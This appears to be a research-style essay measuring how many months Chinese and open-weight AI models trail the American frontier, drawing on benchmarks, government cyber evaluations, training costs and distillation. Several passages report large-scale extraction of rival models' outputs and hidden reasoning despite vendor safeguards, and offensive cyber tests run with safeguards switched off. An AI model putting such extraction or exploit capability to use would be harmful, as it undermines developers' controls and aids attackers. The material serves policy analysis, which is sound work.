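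Changes in the price gap between closed and open models would help to show whether a technological lead is losing its value. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), a largely automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the typical closed model cost 5.6 times as much as the typical open one. Its estimate of the trend is too imprecise to support its headline claim that the gap hasn't moved since 2023, since the estimate is compatible with a gap that shrinks by 23 percent a year or grows by 86 percent. The analysis also uses list prices, whether or not anyone pays them.

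### Good enough or better than the rival

For some tasks, extra ability adds little once a model is good enough. If two models both match invoices to orders accurately enough for a company to trust them, the company will choose the cheaper one, and the country that uses it in more offices will gain more. Klaassen and McDonald think most industrial work is like this, including manufacturing, logistics, healthcare and finance.

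In a contest, a model's value depends on how good the opponent's model is. On a chess-style rating scale without draws, a player 100 points ahead wins 64 percent of games and about 75 percent of best-of-five matches, whether both players are beginners or masters. A follower that improves by 200 points gains nothing if the leader has also improved by 200. Attacking or defending a computer network and trading against other traders are closer to such a contest than to matching invoices. Klaassen and McDonald concede that a few milliseconds may be decisive in certain military uses.

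Greater numbers can make up for lower quality in a contest. The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out early in the twentieth century that when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number. By that rule, twice as many drones can match drones that are each four times as effective. A country that can build and equip drones cheaply might accept a weaker model in each one. The rule fails where one success is enough, such as when an attacker needs only one way into a network.

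A small lead can also be valuable for a while if it makes a model reliable enough for a new kind of work. Cloutier and colleagues date the start of reliable AI agents to Claude Opus 4.5, which they single out for its reliability, even though GPT-5.2 did better on their benchmarks. Until another model is reliable enough for the same work, the leader has no competition for it and can charge more. Once a follower catches up, the price falls and the advantage passes to whoever can use the technology most widely. A laboratory that keeps reaching such thresholds first can earn a lot even if its lead never exceeds a few months.

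China's strategy is most vulnerable to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese planners can be relaxed about trailing by a year or two only because they don't believe in it. If American AI could design better robots, factories and weapons than any human engineer before Chinese AI could, a large stock of robots running on older models would be much less of an advantage.

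## How far the followers in AI are behind

According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese planners accept having models a year or two behind the American ones. In most estimates from 2025 and 2026, the best Chinese or open-weight models are only four to nine months behind the frontier. The estimates differ partly because researchers measure the lag in different ways.

Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, while others compare Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI notes that the two comparisons overlap, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. But they can give different lags. Meta, an American company, released its open-weight Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and Epoch AI rated it on a par with the best closed models until OpenAI's o1-mini appeared seven weeks later.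 During those weeks open-weight models had no lag, while the best Chinese models were still months behind.

### Turning index points into months

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 ECI points (0 to 14). In May 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (7 to 11) for the first five months of that year.

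The researchers changed their method between October and May. In October they took each level of the index and measured how much later open models reached it than closed ones, leaving out levels that no open model had reached yet. In May, for each day, they took the best open model available, found the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than it, and counted the days between the two dates.

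The May method lets the lag grow between releases. Suppose an open model appears four months late and no better open model follows for two months. By the October method the lag is four months, while by the May method it climbs from four to six and averages five. This change in method could explain some of the rise in the estimated lag from 3.5 to 4 months, and 4 is well inside the October confidence interval.

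The measured lag also depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better." The researchers refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits, a test that favors the follower. When they required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

The gap of 8 points gives a check on this. The frontier has recently gained about 15 points a year, so

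8 points ÷ 15 points a year × 12 = 6.4 months

That is close to the stricter figure. The four-month figure is measured from when the frontier moved clearly out of the open models' reach, and the six-month figure from when it first passed their scores. At the same pace, the two-month difference equals about 2.5 points. The conversion depends on the assumed pace, though. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier rose only 12 points, from 147.3 to 159.4, and at that pace 8 points would take eight months.

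Under a strict rule, a tiny difference in score can change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, while GPT-5, from August 2025, had scored 150.00. The strict rule therefore put GLM-5.1 eight months behind. With a tenth of a point more, it would have passed GPT-5 and its lag would have dropped by two months or more. The uncertainty interval on its score ran from 147.6 to 157.1, so a difference of 0.06 is not meaningful.

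Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, the time Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. In this comparison, scores within one point of each other count as equal.

A follower's lag is longer when counted from the release of the model it has matched than from the day the frontier moved past that model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which was five months old. Both "eight months behind" and "five months behind" are fair descriptions. Epoch AI counted from the day the frontier moved on in both studies, so the difference between an average of seven months for China and four for open models must have other causes. An allowance of one point is stricter than the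 5 percent rule, and the longer period includes the 14 months behind GPT-4.

### What American government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). In November 2025 it had found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones (CAISI 2025).

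CAISI uses a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. The chance that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The testers then rescaled ability so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. They gave equal weight to five areas (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and chose their tests before seeing any results. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek means GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on any given task.

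On the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 96 or 97 percent on three competitions where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. The difference was much larger on tests that developers could not easily have trained on. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a restricted set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46 and 79.

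CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four differ mostly in where the two organisations start counting. They broadly agree on how good the best followers were in April 2026. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, and Epoch AI's index put Kimi K2.6, the best open model that month, just above GPT-5.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks it performed like Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. On PortBench, a private test, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 44 percent, so the best Chinese models made no visible progress on this test between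 April and June.

### Cyber skills

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in these skills. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both from February 2026 and four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

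The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long task.

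All the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its GLM-5.2 result does not predict whether open models will match them.

Three months after the jump, the followers had not caught up. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's newest model on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had completed it in six and seven. The assessment also used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never built an attack that could run arbitrary code, while the best American models did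 so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The assessment sensibly gives no lag in months, because a follower's lag behind the April models can't be measured until it matches them, and until then it keeps growing. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the cyber lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, which is again before the jump. Epoch AI's estimate uses different tests from the British ones, so the move from "four to seven" to "six to seven" is not good evidence that the lag grew over the summer. The lag matters to defenders because it is the time they have before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

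### How a gap of 3 percent can be a lag of months

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, reported that the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind the best American one. Its analyst Robert Lea used LiveBench, a leaderboard that combines many kinds of question, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Lea put the gap at 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May.

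Converting a gap in scores into a time lag requires dividing it by the rate at which the leader's score rises. If the best LiveBench score rises by 0.4 points a month, a gap of 2.3 points is a lag of nearly six months. If it rises by 2 points a month, the lag is about five weeks. The percentage doesn't show which lag is right. The same two scores could also be described by saying that DeepSeek lost 14 percent more marks, which sounds much worse.

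The size of a gap also depends on how hard the test is. The table uses CAISI's formula to show how V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, whose odds of solving a given problem differ by a factor of 14, would score on tests of different difficulty.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's score | GPT-5.5's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 96% | 99.7% | 4 |

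The difference in ability is the same in every row, yet the gap in scores is 51 points on a hard test and 4 on an easy one. A leaderboard will also show a small gap if both models can answer many of its questions and neither can answer some of the others. This probably explains part of the narrowing on LiveBench, where only three of the top 15 models were Chinese even as the leading scores converged. Some of the narrowing may still be real, since V4.1 Flash is a newer model than V4 Pro, and the gap fell from 15 percent to 3 in well under a year, which is a large change for one leaderboard.

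### Which way the errors run

Several known problems make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively than their closed rivals do. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of how far V4 Pro lags differ by six months, which is the clearest measure of how much this can matter. Models that developers hold back also get no ECI score, so the true frontier may be ahead of the one researchers use to measure the lag.

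Other problems make the follower look further behind. In 2025 Epoch AI had too few results to score some of the newest open models, and expected that those models would have narrowed the gap. The British institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested. Both government institutes switched off the safeguards on the American models in their cyber tests. That is the right way to measure ability, but most customers can't buy the models in that state.

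Price differences also distort these comparisons, though less obviously. Testers usually give each model the same number of tokens, even though some models' tokens cost far more than others'. An attack run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could run V4 Pro 71 times. Extra attempts don't help with a task that a model can never do, but they help a great deal with one it does occasionally. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts.

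The lag can disappear when models are compared at equal prices. CAISI looked for an American model of similar ability and price to V4 Pro, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It scored 749 ± 46 on CAISI's scale, and V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28. V4 Pro was also cheaper on five of the seven tests with usable cost data, though its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. GPT-5.4 mini was only about a month old, so the American lead among cheap models was close to zero in April 2026.

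Measurements of the lag can make followers look closer or further behind than they are, depending on how recently each side has released a model. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), not because it had gotten worse but because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. An analyst would therefore have reported in July that China was catching up and in September that it was falling back.

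### The claim that the lag is growing

Late in 2026 some commentators argued that China was falling further behind. In a Tom's Hardware news analysis, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November that the lag could reach nine months. He blamed export controls, a crackdown on distillation and "maturing chip stacks", presumably meaning Chinese chips and software that can't yet replace American ones.

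The nine-month figure is a forecast of how bad things might get, so it needs different evidence from the measurements above. Whether it would be much of a change depends on which estimate it is compared with. It is more than double Epoch AI's estimate of four months for open models in early 2026, but only a month longer than CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The causes are plausible, because a follower that loses access to chips and to a stronger model's outputs should slow down, though how much depends on how heavily it relied on them. The timing fits the evidence less well. New curbs mainly affect models still in development, which take months to be released and scored, and American agencies publicly accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation only on 8 September. A wider gap in November could be due more to strong American releases since the summer, which would have pushed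 Chinese models down the rankings even without new restrictions.

### The trend since 2023

Epoch AI's published scores allow a rough check on the trend. For each of six models that were at the frontier when they came out, the table shows how long it took a Chinese model to score as high. The first row treats the two models as equal, as Epoch AI did, because their scores were within a point of each other.

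| Frontier model | First Chinese model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 6 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | 7 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 9 months |
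| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 8 months |

The lag shrank quickly until DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and then lengthened again. Small differences in score determine the lag in some of these rows. On Epoch AI's May 2026 index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.8 points below o3 in December 2025. If it had matched o3, the lag would have been between seven and eight months instead of nine. Noise of that size can't explain the fall from 14 months in the first row to four, but it could account for much of the movement since mid-2025.

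Other measures differ on whether the gap has narrowed recently. The British cyber tests show the lag narrowing between 2025 and 2026, the gap on LiveBench narrowed during 2026, and CAISI's estimate fell from eight months in April to six in June. But the average gap between open and closed models was 7 ECI points up to October 2025 and 8 points in early 2026, a difference within the margin of error. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that general benchmarks have put China months behind throughout the past year, while people in Washington kept describing it as catching up. Qian thinks many of them are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's R1.

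The evidence suggests that the lag fell sharply from 2023 to early 2025 and has since moved between about four and nine months for nearly two years, with no steady direction. This is the pattern we would expect from a follower that had settled at a stable distance, as in the Nelson–Phelps model. If the nine-month forecast came true, the lag, counted as in the table, would equal the lag behind o3 and be five months shorter than the lag behind GPT-4.

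## How much of the catch-up depends on the leader

A lag that holds steady at four to nine months could belong to a follower that does its own research almost as fast as the leader, or to one that advances only because the leader does. The two followers in Gan's scenarios showed that a steady lag fits either kind. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, nevertheless takes the steadiness as a sign of copying in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. It thinks a cycle of a few months, from extracting an American model's outputs to releasing a Chinese model, explains the pattern better than independent innovation does.

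Compute gives a better reason to suspect that followers depend on the leader, because Chinese developers have far less of it and must be making up for the shortage in some other way. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, yet its models are only about six months ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the maker of the GLM models) combined.

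A laboratory short of compute can invent better methods than its richer rivals, reproduce their methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI points out that only inventing better methods could put it ahead of the leader, and that a method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold.

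### Skipping the leader's failures

AI companies use most of their compute on experiments rather than on the final training runs that produce the models they release. Suppose a leader spends $9 on experiments for every $1 on the final run. A follower that knew exactly which experiments had worked could build the same model for a tenth of the money, which would cancel a tenfold spending disadvantage.

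Real followers save much less. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on final training. A competitor can see that a released model is good at mathematics, but it can't see the training data, settings or order of steps, so it has to find these by trial. Original research could also explain the spending, since both companies do it and it takes experiments however much they have borrowed. Without knowing how much they would have spent without a leader, it's hard to say how much the leader saved them.

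Followers save some money by buying training material later. Frontier companies pay high prices for new datasets and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says that suppliers often sell the same material to more customers some months later, at much lower prices.

Followers may save the most effort by learning from the leader what to work on. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who said that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. If this single account is true, the leader showed that language models were worth a company's entire effort. Counts of compute don't include this kind of help, and a leader can't withhold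 it once its product is on sale.

### Rebuilding what the leader did not publish

A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. DeepMind had not yet published the details, so the team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or the training methods. Its program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2, and took about half the compute by Epoch AI's estimate.

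OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect. Several laboratories produced their own reasoning models within months, most famously DeepSeek's R1, and some used much less training compute. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had the method working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. If so, a rival with plenty of compute and skilled staff needed almost no time to reproduce the method, and the delay before rival products appeared had other causes.

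Part of that delay is training time. Even a follower that understood the leader's method on the day of release would need a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader carried on. Adding a few weeks to work out the details gives a lag of about four months, which is also the shortest lag Epoch AI has recorded for China. A follower that copies only released models therefore can't get much closer unless its training runs become shorter or the leader stops.

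Rebuilding also helps the leader. *America First*, by mtslive, reports that American laboratories read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, and that several Chinese techniques have become central to American models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a Western laboratory that learned from Moonshot AI's open Kimi model when it built its own model, Inkling. Researchers also move in both directions. Epoch AI therefore doubts that rebuilding favours followers by anything like a factor of ten.

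Training costs give a rough idea of how much cheaper it is to follow. DeepSeek-V3 came six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used about an eighth as much compute. The general fall in training costs explains part of that saving. At the rate Abiri cites, 70 percent a year, costs would fall to 55 percent of their original level in six months, but DeepSeek's run cost less than a quarter of that reduced amount. Costs would have to fall by about 98 percent a year to explain the whole saving.

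The comparison is crude. Abiri's figure is in dollars and partly reflects cheaper chips, so the compute needed probably fell more slowly and the unexplained part is even larger. Estimates of training compute can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI puts R1 at a tenth of o1's compute, but it describes its figure for o1 as a speculative guess. The unexplained part could be borrowed knowledge, good engineering by DeepSeek, or waste by the leader. Astral Codex Ten sees no strong evidence that DeepSeek's models or Kimi K2 were unusually efficient. If that is right, good engineering explains less of the unexplained part.

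### Learning from the leader's outputs

Early in training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a huge collection, most of it from the internet. In distillation, a student model learns to predict what a stronger teacher model wrote. In the strict sense, the student learns the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. Outsiders rarely see those probabilities, so they normally train on the teacher's finished answers, and most people now call that distillation too.

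Distillation has become more useful as the leader's own training has become more expensive. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their compute for this and related techniques, compared with a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that trains on the resulting model's answers gets many of the solutions without repeating the trial and error.

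DeepSeek's experiments are the best public evidence of how well this works. The company used R1 to write about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models on them. One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The table compares students of different sizes, all built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with their teacher, R1, on a hard mathematics competition (AIME), an easier set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token.

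| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on the easier mathematics problems but did little better than guessing on the four-option science questions. A follower could therefore look close to the leader or far behind depending on which test results it published. When Epoch AI converted the results into compute, it found that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA but hundreds of times or more on MATH.

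DeepSeek was distilling its own model, R1, so it had all of the model's written reasoning to work with. A company that distils a rival's model sees less, particularly now that Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning.

Evidence on broad ability is weaker. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so distillation can explain at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI distilled its "mini" models from its larger ones, and they come close in direct comparisons; human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

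More data wouldn't remove every limit on distillation. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning, because a model generally needs its own practice before it can reason reliably in many settings. The leader can also keep its best model private or sell it only to selected customers.

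In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert says he thinks the benefits of distillation vary by skill. A laboratory with no training process for a skill can improve enormously by collecting some data from the model that does it best. But most distillation is more mundane, and uses a strong model to clean up and refine data the laboratory already has.

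### Putting distillation into months

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a sixteenfold compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets followers recover about 6.5 of those months.

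The two estimates roughly agree once both are expressed as compute. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. Distillation's 6.5 months are then worth two doublings, or four times as much compute, which fits Epoch AI's "several times". But the estimates aren't independent, because both draw on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, an effect of about the same size.

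ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind somebody else. Including cheaper datasets, theft and ideas picked up in conversation, it estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without American progress to follow. Others estimate a much larger effect. The America First Policy Institute thinks the American lead without distillation might be "far larger than seven months", but gives no figure.

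### Accusations and replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and counted about 16 million exchanges, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. If each exchange ran to 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax could have collected more than 100 billion tokens, at least 25 times what DeepSeek used in its own experiments. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba collected 151 million of them and mainly sought outputs on software engineering and long tasks. Coding is also the area where China is closest to the United States, in ChinaTalk's view.

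The American government has made similar accusations. On 23 April the White House's science office concluded in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House said the company had trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories, as Chris McGuire reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called the extraction "aggressive, malicious and targeted", as quoted by The Korea Times.

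Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the idea that distillation explains their progress, according to Ahmed. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary by Chinese academics, defends the practice more than it denies it. It calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique and objects to American companies describing it as theft and a threat to national security. The technique is common, and the dispute is mostly about permission. Sequoia Capital notes that a Western laboratory may legally learn from an open Chinese model but may not use the outputs of GPT or Claude in the same way.

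Message counts measure how much the companies collected, but not how much it improved their models. Some of the traffic may have been for testing, or may have produced data the companies never used. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Resemblance between models is weak evidence that one was trained on another's outputs. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but the internet text that every laboratory trains on now includes a lot of output from those two models. Epoch AI mentions analysts who concluded from word choice that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek.

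### What the followers invented

Chinese laboratories have done important work of their own. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs. It also developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that Chinese models "are not excellent only because of distillation". More than half of the leading AI researchers, measured by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, although many of them work in America.

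A shortage of compute can also encourage invention. A small laboratory has more reason to try a risky method that might save a lot of compute, while a company about to spend heavily on one training run tends to use methods it knows. But Epoch AI thinks the rich laboratories have the overall advantage. They can run more experiments and test whether an idea still works at large scale, and they pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices. OpenAI and Google produced the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. The number of major algorithmic advances made outside China is evidence against the view that it keeps up mainly through better algorithms.

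Some Chinese executives seem to agree. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that if China didn't close the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has since banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost, quoted in AI Under Heaven, gave another reason. It paraphrased Zhang as saying that distilling Claude only replicates what Claude can already do, so distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever lead to overtaking.

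In The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thought China could realistically catch up in that time. Yao and others in the industry mainly blamed China's lag on scarce compute, export controls and the lack of advanced chipmaking machines.

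Better evidence on how much distillation helps followers may come soon. Anthropic says its latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. If the defences hold and distillation is worth six months, Chinese releases should fall noticeably further behind over the following year. But the United States has also been tightening access to chips, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of them, so a growing lag wouldn't show which restriction had caused it. ByteDance could help separate the two effects. If it keeps to its ban on distillation and still keeps pace with rivals that distil, distillation matters less than its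 critics think.

### If the leader stopped

Gan puts the follower's two sources of progress into one equation:

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The first term on the right-hand side is the follower's own research, which starts at a rate a and grows at the rate γ as compute accumulates. It also rises with φ, which measures how much the follower's own AI helps with its research. The δ term is diffusion, which depends on the gap between F and F_B. Capability is 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 when it surpasses human scientists in every field, so the model describes a race that has not started yet.

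Gan's follower starts 5.8 points behind on a 100-point scale. It gains 0.62 points a month from diffusion and 0.14 from its own research, so diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress. The table shows the equation's results, using Gan's values, after the leader halts.

| Months since the leader halted | Gap (points) | Gain from diffusion per month | Gain from own research per month |
|---|---|---|---|
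| 0 | 5.8 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |

The follower closes 60 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Over the full 12 months, diffusion accounts for a little more than half of the catch-up, down from 81 percent on the first day. If the follower's own research had stayed at 0.14 points a month instead of growing, catching up would have taken about 16 months.

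The 81 percent is calculated from forecasters' judgments of the lag (six months) and the catch-up time (12 months), along with assumptions about how research speeds up. Gan chose a and δ so that the model would reproduce those two numbers. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speed, a 12-month catch-up time would imply that the follower gets 94 percent of its progress from diffusion if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. Estimates of China's actual lag cover the whole range from four to eight months.

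Gan also varies how much the follower does on its own. Every follower in the next table starts six months behind, and all but the last start at the same speed.

| Share of progress from diffusion at the start | Own research, relative to the leader's at the same capability | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
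| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None (same compute as the leader) | 100% | 4.4 months |

How long a leader could pause therefore depends heavily on which row describes China. The main follower in Gan's model does only as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, whereas 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk both put Chinese compute at about a sixteenth of America's, or 6 percent. If the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and the same six-month lag, diffusion's share falls to about 65 percent and the catch-up time falls to about nine and a half months, which is still longer than the lag but less than twice as long.

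A leader that halts could gain time by cutting off diffusion at the same moment. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If all diffusion ended on the day the leader halted, the follower would need about 20 months. A complete cut-off is unrealistic because the follower would keep everything the leader had already published and could still study models already on sale.

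The leader's safety margin is smaller if the countries pause first and race later. Suppose both countries pause for a year while their compute keeps growing, and the follower then secretly starts again. In Gan's main scenario, the follower needs 8.6 months to reach the leader instead of 12, and after a two-year pause it needs 5.7. The gap in capability is the same in each case, but the follower has far more chips to close it with. A leader that judged its safety margin by capability alone would not notice that the margin was shrinking.

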